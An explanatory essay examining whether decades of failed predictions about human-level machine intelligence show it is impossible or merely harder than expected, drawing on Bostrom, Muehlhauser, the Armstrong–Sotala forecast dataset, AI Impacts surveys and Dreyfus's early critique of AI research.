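# Whether past failed AI predictions show that machine intelligence is impossible or only harder than expected

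## What did Bostrom say follows from the failed predictions?

Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a machine that can do most human intellectual work at least as well as a typical person. People have expected it since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, and many of them put a date on it. The early dates passed without the machine. Forecasters named later dates, and twice, in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, disappointment grew strong enough that funding for artificial intelligence (AI) shrank and the field fell out of fashion. Out of this history comes a familiar argument:

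1. Since the 1940s, people have predicted that HLMI would arrive by one date or another.
2. The dates came and the machine did not.
3. Therefore HLMI will never arrive.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, answered the argument that failed predictions show machine intelligence is impossible in the first few pages of *Superintelligence* (2014). The book is about what might happen after machines surpass people in general intelligence, so the rest of it would have no point if that argument were right.

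### The passage in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom first concedes that the predictions failed. When computers were new, forecasters often expected machines with human-like general intelligence in about twenty years. Since then, he says, the expected date has receded by about one year per year. On that pattern, a forecaster in 1950 would predict 1970 and one in 1990 would predict 2010. In 2014, futurists still thought such machines were a couple of decades away.

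Bostrom suggests that twenty years is simply a convenient distance for a prediction, because it is near enough to hold an audience but far enough off that a string of breakthroughs nobody can yet describe might have happened by then. Shorter forecasts are easier to check against the present, because most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use. Twenty years may also be roughly what remains of a forecaster's career, which limits the embarrassment if the prediction is wrong.

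*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of online discussion notes on the chapter, compares some of Bostrom's claims with a collection of public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, had commissioned. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the collection and found that people are especially willing to predict AI about twenty years out. The typical predicted wait changed little between predictions made before 2000 and those made after, which the notes count as weak support for the idea that forecasters follow incentives more than information. There is less support for the guess that people place the date just beyond their own working lives. If they did, older forecasters should name nearer dates, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was only −0.017.

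If the convenience story is even partly right, it weakens the argument from failure. Dates that people chose because they were comfortable never carried much information about machines, so we learn less about machines when those dates turn out to be wrong. (For the same reason, a new prediction of twenty years should not reassure anyone.) Bostrom does not make this argument himself. He writes that some individuals overpredicted AI in the past, and that from this "it does not follow that AI is impossible or will never be developed".

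Bostrom says progress has been slower than expected mainly because the technical difficulties were greater than the field's founders foresaw in the 1950s and 1960s. He leaves open how great those difficulties are and how far researchers still are from overcoming them. He adds that a problem that looks hopelessly complicated sometimes has a surprisingly simple solution, "though the reverse is probably more common".

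That last clause counts against optimism. Later in the chapter, Bostrom gives examples of problems that proved easier than expected and problems that proved harder. Chess needed only a special-purpose algorithm on fast hardware, although several experts in the late 1950s had thought that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect. The resulting program could only play chess. Common sense and the understanding of ordinary language proved so hard that many researchers came to regard them as equivalent in difficulty to building a generally intelligent machine.

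### What exactly would be impossible?

The term "HLMI" is not very definite, which makes the three-line argument less definite too. In the passage, Bostrom describes machines with common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. For surveys of experts, he uses the definition that respondents saw, a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This definition is closer to testable, but it counts professions, many of which require physical as well as mental work.

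*Superintelligence Reading Group*, the notes on the earlier part of the chapter, lists further ambiguities in the term "human-level AI". It could mean a machine that matches a human at any price, or one that does so for no more than a human costs, and the two would affect the economy very differently. It could also mean matching a typical worker or the best one. Measuring by jobs replaced would have the absurd result that tractors counted as human-level AI long ago, because almost everybody once worked in farming.

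Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is now the more common name for roughly the same target, but the new name has not brought more agreement. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that the shared term gives a false impression of a shared goal, and they decline to add a definition of their own. One definition they discuss, OpenAI's, is based on outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". A prediction can therefore fail on one definition and come true on another. None of these definitions includes consciousness, so someone who is certain that no machine will ever feel anything can still expect HLMI. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a reply to critics, Bostrom points out that he had made no claim about whether future machines would be conscious.

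"Impossible" needs the same care, because people use it for at least four different things.

In the strictest sense, a thing is impossible if it contradicts logic or the laws of physics, as a perpetual motion machine does. Bostrom's *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), published in the journal *Futures* in 2003, briefly argues that human-level intelligence is evidently possible in this sense because humans have it. This establishes that some arrangement of matter can have human-level intelligence. Extending the argument to computers requires the further premise that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain produces intelligence. Bostrom partly assumed this premise in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He set aside Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's proposal that thought depends on quantum effects in the brain, saying that he found it implausible and would not argue the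 matter there.

A thing can also be logically consistent and yet require more computation than any physical machine could perform. *Superintelligence* gives the example of the ideal Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to every way the world could be and correctly updates these probabilities with each observation. Even if the only possible worlds were single computer screens of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each on or off, there would be 2^1,000,000 of them, more than the number of computations Bostrom expects ever to take place in the observable universe. So nobody will build this agent, but HLMI doesn't require one, since human beings are not ideal Bayesian agents either.

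Much more often, "impossible" means infeasible by one particular method. Suppose a program looks for a proof by trying every sequence of steps, with five options at each line. A five-line proof takes at most 5^5 = 3,125 trials. A fifty-line proof takes up to about 8.9 × 10^34, which would keep a machine running a billion billion trials a second busy for nearly three billion years. Mathematicians regularly write fifty-line proofs because they don't search that way.

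Critics regularly conclude that machine intelligence is impossible when their arguments show at most that it is difficult. Jerry Ravetz objected that large software systems develop so many bugs that the bugs cancel out the gains. Bostrom answered that this works at best against the classical approach to AI, with its explicit hand-written rules, and has less force against systems modelled on the brain's tolerance for error. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024) makes the same complaint about a recent book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who hold that nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. According to the article, they show that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematical techniques, but not that it is logically impossible, and perfect modelling may not be necessary.

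Finally, HLMI might be possible in all these senses and still never exist. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom allowed that the problem could be too difficult for human brains ever to solve, but also said that it is solvable in principle. These statements are compatible because a solution can exist without anybody finding it. People could also find the solution and decline to use it. In 1998, Bostrom thought this unlikely, given the economic and military rewards, though he could imagine strong political opposition once machines came near the human level.

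The researchers whose predictions failed had tried particular methods on particular computers. Their failures are most directly evidence about those methods, and they did not test whether the laws of physics allow machine intelligence.

### "It does not follow" and "it is no evidence"

Bostrom is right to reject the argument from failed predictions, because it is deductively invalid. Suppose engineers complete the first HLMI in 2060. Every prediction that named 1970, 1985 or 2000 would still be false, so both premises would be true, but the conclusion that machine intelligence is impossible would be false. This scenario only has to be possible, not likely, to show that the argument is invalid.

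Two of the pioneers expected a computer to be world chess champion by the late 1960s. That prediction failed, but a computer beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A defender therefore can't rescue the deduction that machine intelligence is impossible by adding the premise that whatever people have repeatedly and wrongly predicted never happens.

But most people who cite the record mean only that so many failures make success less probable, and a counterexample doesn't refute a claim about probability. Someone with fifty keys may be unsure whether any of them opens a door. After forty have failed, she can't conclude that the door will stay shut, but she has more reason to suspect it than when she began. How much more depends on how many of the plausible keys she has tried and whether the trials were fair. If the first forty were cut from cardboard, for example, their failure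 would not be evidence about the lock.

In a 1998 paper, Bostrom argued that AI's past failures were no evidence that machine intelligence is impossible, which is a much stronger claim than that they don't prove it impossible. One section is titled "Why the past failure of AI is no argument against its future success", and it says that the stagnation of the seventies and eighties "goes no way towards showing that AI will forever remain unfeasible". His reason was hardware. He estimated that human-like performance needs at least 10^14 operations a second, and possibly as much as 10^17, while AI researchers had been stuck at about 10^6, which was too slow by a factor of at least a hundred million. He argued that no program could have succeeded on such machines, and that the cause of the failure would soon be gone because adequate machines were by then in sight.

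If Bostrom is right that the early attempts would have failed whatever their software, their failure is not evidence of how hard the software is to write. But this claim is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The figure of 10^14 is an estimate of what the brain does, and cleverer programs might have needed less, in which case the early attempts failed partly for lack of good ideas. The software problem may also be insoluble, even if nobody has fairly tested it. Bostrom offered what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists might know enough for brain-inspired software in about fifteen years.

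In a postscript from October 2005, Bostrom noted that the fastest supercomputer had passed the lower estimate, with 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. That does not refute him, since he had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get such machines, and the higher estimate was still far off. In March 2008 he added that he put the probability of superintelligence (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field) by 2033 at less than 50%, although he had said in the abstract that he would make a case for its arrival in the first third of the century.

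The version in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* is more cautious. There Bostrom grants that the annals of AI are "littered with broken promises" and says only that some wrong predictions are not "a good ground for concluding" that nobody will ever create it, which leaves open that they are weak evidence for that conclusion. He adds that assuming AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. By 2014 he treated hardware as just one item in a list of causes, along with poor search methods, brittle representations and scarce data, and claimed only that "it does not follow" from the failed predictions that AI will never be created.

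So the passage in *Superintelligence* gives no reason to revise the probability of machine intelligence. The chapter even describes a pattern that supports sceptics better than missed dates do, because it is harder to attribute to forecasters' vanity. Bostrom quotes a critic who saw the history of AI as a series of limited successes in particular areas, each followed by failure to reach the broader goals it had seemed to promise, and Bostrom says that by the end of the 1980s this complaint was justified.

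The one lesson Bostrom himself draws from the record concerns dates. He writes near the end of the chapter that AI researchers have not been good at predicting progress in their own field. They typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system work robustly in the real world and overrated their own favourite techniques. People who said that machines would "never" do this or that have also been wrong repeatedly. Their errors support the case for HLMI less than it may seem, because they were mostly wrong about single tasks, and the chess programs showed that a machine can master a single task without general intelligence.

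With this in mind, Bostrom looked at the expert surveys of the time, whose combined medians gave human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. He thought the last figure was too confident. A 10% chance that HLMI would still not exist seemed too low to him even for 2100. The surveys asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so wars and collapses cannot account for the probability he wanted to add beyond 2100. That probability must cover the chances that the problem is very hard, that it is insoluble, or that people choose not to solve it. He did not say how likely he thought each of these was.

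## What did people predict, and how wrong were they?

Bostrom writes that forecasters in every decade expected human-like machines in about twenty years. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who was studying AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making foundation, tracked down the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context. He places the peak of optimism between 1956, when many of the first AI researchers met at a Dartmouth College conference, and 1973. He also found that later writers often exaggerate this optimism. Some famous predictions came with qualifications that people usually omit when quoting them, and a journalist may have invented the most extreme one.

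### The pioneers' dates

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether people who converse with it in writing can tell it from a human. According to *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), he estimated that machines would pass 30% of the time by 2000. They did not. But a machine could reach this fairly modest target without being able to do most people's work, so his estimate was never really a prediction of HLMI. Elsewhere Armstrong and Sotala omit the 30% and say only that Turing predicted an AI would pass the test by 2000.

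Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first reasoning programs with Allen Newell, was bolder in a 1957 talk. He said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He didn't say how many years that would take, but he predicted some narrower achievements within ten years, including that a computer would be the world's chess champion and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

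The chess prediction was due in 1967 and came true in 1997, so it took forty years instead of ten. We cannot measure the error in the music prediction this way, because Simon did not say how many critics had to agree or what counted as considerable value. We also cannot yet measure the error in a failed HLMI prediction. If someone predicted HLMI by 1978, the date was too early, but we will not know by how much until HLMI exists.

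Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services.

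This context changes how we should read Simon's prediction about workplaces in 1980, but not his claim about what machines would be able to do, which was wrong. People can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. Simon himself separated the technology from the economics. He thought machines would be capable of any work, but that people would keep the jobs in which the machines' lead was smallest. The passage doesn't make clear whether he had in mind one general machine or a different machine for each job.

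I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave dates four times. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, within a factor of one and a half, so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that someone would build one within a hundred years, which he thought only more likely than not. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for a machine that could design better machines and so set off an explosive development in science. He put the cost at 10 to the power of 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or roughly $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that the twentieth century would see an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. By 1970 his date for that machine was about 1994, give or take ten years.

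All these dates have passed, and the prediction for 1978 was more than forty years too early. Between 1959 and 1970, Good moved his central estimate from 1979 to 1994. That is a delay of fifteen years in eleven, faster than the one year per year that Bostrom describes. Good may have moved the date partly because he was predicting something more ambitious by 1970, a machine that outdoes everyone rather than a useful brain.

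The MIT AI researcher Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but the sentence is not strictly false because he said "may". In 1967 he hedged much less, saying he was convinced that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that prediction failed in the 1990s.

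### The quotation in *Life*

The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970. The journalist Brad Darrach reported him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later its powers would be incalculable. Darrach wrote that other researchers found the timetable wishful and said they would need fifteen years.

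Minsky denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print, and he still called it made up in an interview published in 1997. His denial alone would be weak evidence, since the prediction looks foolish, but Darrach's article is also unreliable on points that anyone can check. Darrach called Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the Stanford robot he was writing about. He also wrote that the robot could roam the moon for months without instructions from earth, when it could barely manage a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

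So the *Life* quotation should not count as a failed prediction by Minsky, though he may not have been cautious in 1970. He later recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years to build. But Muehlhauser could trace Minsky's use of that estimate back only to 1981, and Minsky's writing from 1967 suggests that he expected an intelligent machine much sooner.

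### People who expected a longer wait

McCarthy's own forecast was "five to 500 years", a range he was using by 1972. In 1977 he told a reporter that the work needed conceptual breakthroughs, and he put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Nobody could prove such a forecast wrong in his lifetime, but it may well be an honest statement of what he knew. He seems to have adopted it after being disappointed. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade, and McCarthy said in 2006 that the Dartmouth meeting had fallen short of his expectations mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought.

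Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was at Dartmouth too, and his expectations look reasonable even now. In 1961 he granted that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate it. But he thought this was little help, because the imitation would run much more slowly than the brain and somebody would first have to describe the brain in complete detail, which nobody could do. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a new type of computer. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances in some kinds of programming within ten or twenty years, but he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, "if we ever have to cross" that bridge.

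The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider is harder to classify, because his forecast could be recorded as 1980 or as "don't know", depending on how much of it is quoted. In a widely read 1960 paper, he passed on an estimate from a group studying research for the US Air Force that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He reckoned that this left five years to develop a close partnership between people and computers and fifteen years to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

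The optimists did not persuade everyone. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computers was almost completely false. Minsky added that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory, although he doubted it. (A smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times faster than the 704.) Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

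Muehlhauser tried to guess which side he would have taken. He thinks he might well have shared the optimism of people like Simon and Minsky if he had studied for less than fifteen hours, mostly by talking to them. With more than forty hours of study, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of the field. He admits that he is guessing with hindsight.

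### Tasks that machines would "never" do

Some sceptics went further than Shannon and said that machines could not do certain things at all. A popular doctrine was that with a computer "you only get out what you put in", so a program could never be better at something than the person who wrote it. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to play as well as a good county player, and far better than Samuel. Donald Michie wrote in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) that this had helped to discredit the cruder forms of the doctrine.

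Mortimer Taube, a librarian whose 1961 book was one of the earliest against AI, argued that computers could not translate between human languages. He reasoned that translators need intuition, because words in different languages don't match one to one, and that computers can't have intuition. He also seems to have argued that machines cannot learn, although he admitted that some programs were already learning to play games.

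Machine translation is now an everyday service, but for a long time Taube looked right to rule it out. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. Michie, himself an AI researcher, called language interpretation a graveyard of well-financed projects. Had Taube said "not in the next ten years", he would have made one of the better forecasts of the period. Both chess and translation proved possible, but Simon expected success at chess too early, and Taube, if we read "never" as a very late date, expected success at translation too late.

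### The survey of 1972

Most early publications on AI gave no date for HLMI at all, as Muehlhauser points out. Researchers who expected a long wait may simply have had less reason to write about it. The best check on this is a poll from 1972 that Michie published the following year, in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. In Muehlhauser's reading of the results, 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later still. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

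The middle group is less informative than it looks. The poll apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years, according to *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* by AI Impacts, a research project that collects evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. Anyone who thought 35 years likely had to choose one or the other. The poll also did not ask how confident respondents were. But rounding can't explain the 42% who chose more than 50 years.

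Katja Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, used the poll to argue that AI researchers gave up their early optimism quickly. The median answer was fifty years, while almost all later surveys up to the time she wrote had medians of thirty to forty years. She also observed that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been shown to be wrong.

That count has since changed, because the fifty-year predictions came due in 2022 and HLMI had not arrived. About 59% of the respondents were therefore too optimistic, which is the usual error. The other 42% were right, since they said only that it would take longer than fifty years. This is a much better result than the pioneers' own dates would suggest, and it comes from the same field at nearly the same time.

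### What the boom of the 1980s was about

The next wave of enthusiasm, in the early 1980s, was for expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's rules to one narrow task. Companies were buying them, and one that configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

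Muehlhauser thinks this boom was mainly about useful narrow products rather than HLMI, though he calls the evidence mixed. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of genuine machine intelligence, but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, at which experienced researchers warned one another about inflated expectations. Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, counts against Muehlhauser's view.

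If Muehlhauser is right, only one of the two collapses people cite was a failure of HLMI predictions. The slump of the late 1980s disappointed investors, but few experts had predicted when HLMI would arrive. In the main collection of published forecasts, he found only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on when computers would match the estimated computing power of a brain, and had little to do with expert systems.

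### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned that collection, and Armstrong and Sotala were the first to analyse it. It held 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with human-comparable abilities. To compare these dates, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if they named a year with a probability of 50%, he took that year. Where a source reported many experts' opinions, he used the median expert's. When a forecaster dated only a somewhat weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date without adjusting it. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years".

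These rules are sensible, but they discard a lot of information. The midpoint rule would turn McCarthy's five to 500 years into a prediction of 252 years, which he never made. The rule for groups of experts can reduce a whole survey to one entry, and the 1972 poll went into the collection this way, with the same weight as one person's guess. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong invited readers to make their own estimates from the original statements. He also disclosed that one of the predictions was his own, made in 2007 for the year 2207, and that he no longer stood by it.

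Armstrong and Sotala found very little agreement among the predictions, and experts' dates were commonly fifty years apart. The only clear cluster was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range included 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed had much the same spread of waiting times. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from those that had already failed.

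The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for how each forecaster had arrived at the date, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That entry appeared for 62 predictions and not for the other 33, which matches Armstrong and Sotala's counts of experts and non-experts. The label apparently covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, so an AI researcher who argued from a model was counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Good and Moravec, were counted in both groups, and Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, was counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

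Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. The table below gives his results, with median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the collection.

| Forecasters | Expect AI in 10–25 years | Expect AI in over 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
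| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups' predictions differ, but the groups are tiny. Since 2000 there were thirteen AGI researchers, sixteen other AI researchers and six people in each of the remaining groups. The difference removes a reason to think that experts predict no differently from anybody else, but it doesn't show that they predict better, since it is still unknown whose dates are closest.

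### Is it always twenty years away?

AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries gathered in a biased way. It also dropped the midpoints, which could put "in about 100 years" and "within 100 years" fifty years apart. For each statement, it instead recorded the latest year by which the forecaster implied that AI was less likely than not, the earliest year by which it was more likely than not, or both. "About 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "not by 2080" gives only the first.

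In the cleaned data, the median predicted wait is 30 years, not 20. The wait hardly changes with the date of the prediction (correlation 0.13), which fits Bostrom's picture of a predicted date that keeps receding. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, so they are a poor test of whether forecasters have always said this.

 

The six earliest predictions, all from before 1980, gave shorter waits than the rest, and all six fall below the 30-year median. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability of all six would be (1/2)^6, or about 1.6%. That overstates the case a little, because the pioneers knew one another's views and did not guess independently. Still, predictions varied enough over time that "always twenty years away" is a poor description of the history. It fits about a third of published forecasts, but the median in the 1972 poll was fifty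 years, and few people gave dates in the years that followed.

Good kept moving his date, as the saying suggests forecasters do, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The wait he predicts therefore gets shorter every year. The average predicted wait can stay at thirty years even if nobody changes their mind, because new forecasters keep joining.

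Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from a series of interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. People working for MIRI assembled the collection. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the group of futurists, and MIRI had created the website that published most of the interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers who knew other people, in machine learning for example, would have found rather different dates.

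### Who publishes a date

Even a wider search would probably turn up too many early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. Someone who expects HLMI in ten years has more cause to worry and write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers prefer the more alarming book. An author writing about the year 2050 will mention HLMI if she expects it by then, but she may leave it out if she expects it in 2080, and her prediction will go unrecorded. People also tend to enter a field when they are hopeful about it, which biases surveys of researchers as well as their books.

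People who compile predictions can add to the bias. Kurzweil bet on his prediction for 2029 against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, but the original collection listed only Kurzweil's side as a prediction. People also like to publish opinions that will surprise their readers, which can skew predictions in either direction, because "in three centuries" or "never" can surprise readers as much as "in ten years".

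Surveys suffer less from these biases. Answering takes little effort, respondents are usually anonymous, and most decide to take part before they see the question. When AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people, three survey medians fell within the range of the statements. The other four differed by −2, +7, +11 and +23 years, where a plus means the survey gave the later date. AI Impacts very roughly estimates the typical bias at less than a decade. That is too small to explain why Good's predicted date of 1978 was wrong by more than forty years, but it is a reason to trust surveys more than public statements.

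The most optimistic predictions have the earliest dates, so they are the first that can be marked as failed, and the sample already leaned towards optimism. When Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failures in 2012, the other 80 forecasts had not yet come due.

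## Why did the early predictions fail?

Bostrom argues that the early predictions failed because intelligent machines were technically harder to build than the pioneers foresaw. On its own, this explains little, because any project that runs late was in some sense harder than expected. It becomes more informative if we can name the difficulties, because we can then check whether progress came once researchers had removed them, as it should have if they caused the delay.

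### Searches that grow too fast

Many early programs worked by searching, which meant trying sequences of steps until one reached the goal, such as a proof or a winning position. In Bostrom's example of a theorem prover with five options at each line, finding a proof of n lines takes up to 5^n trials, which is far too many for a fifty-line proof. Computer scientists call this growth the combinatorial explosion.

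A faster computer hardly helps. Each extra line multiplies the work by five, so a machine a thousand times faster can manage only four more lines in the same time, and one a million times faster can manage eight. A program can reach fifty lines only if it leaves nearly all the sequences untried, so it needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing which sequences to try. The early programs had poor heuristics and made little use of planning or prior knowledge about the problem.

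The number of possibilities a program must consider grows faster in some tasks than in others. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, compared checkers with chess. Checkers has only two kinds of move, captures are compulsory and the pieces block one another, so a program could look as many as twenty moves ahead. In chess the possibilities multiply too fast for that. Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, which could easily have led people to expect similar success in chess soon.

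### Small successes

In the 1950s sceptics often said that no machine could ever do some particular task. Researchers answered by writing a program that did it in a microworld, a small artificial domain in which they had spelled out everything relevant. SHRDLU, for example, obeyed instructions typed in English, but only about simulated blocks. Such a program refutes the claim that no machine could do the task, but it is a poor basis for predicting that machines will soon do it in the ordinary world, because it gives little idea of how long that will take.

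Herbert Gelernter's program for proving theorems in geometry, completed in 1959, had some early success with simple theorems. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 they were still not doing so.

Machine translation followed a similar course. Programmers quickly built mechanical dictionaries that replaced words one at a time, and many of them felt that a working system was close. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked in the field, later explained that they had solved many problems, but only the simplest ones. According to Dreyfus, five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research in ten years. The research mostly gave them a better idea of how complicated language is.

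Bar-Hillel named the mistake the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, described it as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so even a trivial improvement brings them closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

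Comparing early AI programs to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is a little unfair. We know that climbing higher will never get the monkey there because we know how people did it. Nobody knew what a finished intelligent machine would look like, so nobody could tell whether a given program was an early version of the right approach or a dead end. The pioneers were wrong to treat a first success as a measure of the distance left, but stalled progress doesn't show that the first success led nowhere.

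### Tasks that people find easy

The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference said that ten people working for a summer could make a significant advance on problems such as using language and forming concepts. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to judge the proposal by what people knew at the time and found it surprisingly good. The organisers, who included McCarthy, Minsky and Shannon, had as much expertise as anyone could have before the field existed. They broke the problem into parts and already knew that exhaustive search was inefficient.

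Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the organisers were confident because they had often solved hard problems by making a simple model and then elaborating it. Computers were already doing calculations that only very skilled people could do, and there was no obvious reason to think that understanding an English sentence would be harder. But the IBM 701, a computer of the time, had about nine kilobytes of memory. Anyone who expected intelligence from such a machine had to assume that most of what the brain does is unnecessary for intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues say that in 1955 it was not obvious whether this assumption was right.

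The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that this kind of misjudgement is natural because we are largely unconscious of how complex our own thinking is. She quotes Moravec's argument that perception and movement evolved over a billion years, and that deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top. We notice the effort of long division but not of recognising a face, so someone who judges a task by how hard it feels will expect a machine to recognise faces easily.

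This explains why the errors mostly went in one direction, which the combinatorial explosion does not explain. If the pioneers had simply been uncertain, they should have overestimated some difficulties and underestimated others. They did overestimate how much general intelligence chess requires, but this error also encouraged optimism, because every improvement in chess programs then looked like an improvement in general intelligence.

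### Dreyfus's critique

Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited him through his brother, who worked there, to evaluate the AI research led by Newell and Simon. The title refers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

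Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had early success and then stalled, and that pattern recognition had little success of any kind. In 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. Dreyfus argued that the stalls all happened because people process information in three ways that programs could not imitate.

Dreyfus used the term "fringe consciousness" for awareness of cues that a person does not consider one by one. Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud, who first noticed that an opponent's rook was undefended and only then worked through possible moves. Human players consider far fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so this player can hardly have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus thought that cues from the whole board had drawn the player's attention to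 it.

People can also tell what is essential to a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned a proof by ignoring inessential details and filling them in later. But the programmers had decided beforehand that eight of the twelve rules made essential changes and four did not. Dreyfus thought this decision was the part that took insight.

Finally, people tolerate ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one distance when said to a child in a crowd and another when said to a fellow scientist at a bomb test, and nobody needs an exact figure. Dreyfus borrowed another example from Bar-Hillel, in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and "the box was in the pen". Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program would work this out. He thought a machine would need a universal encyclopedia,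 and that the number of facts people know is in some sense infinite.

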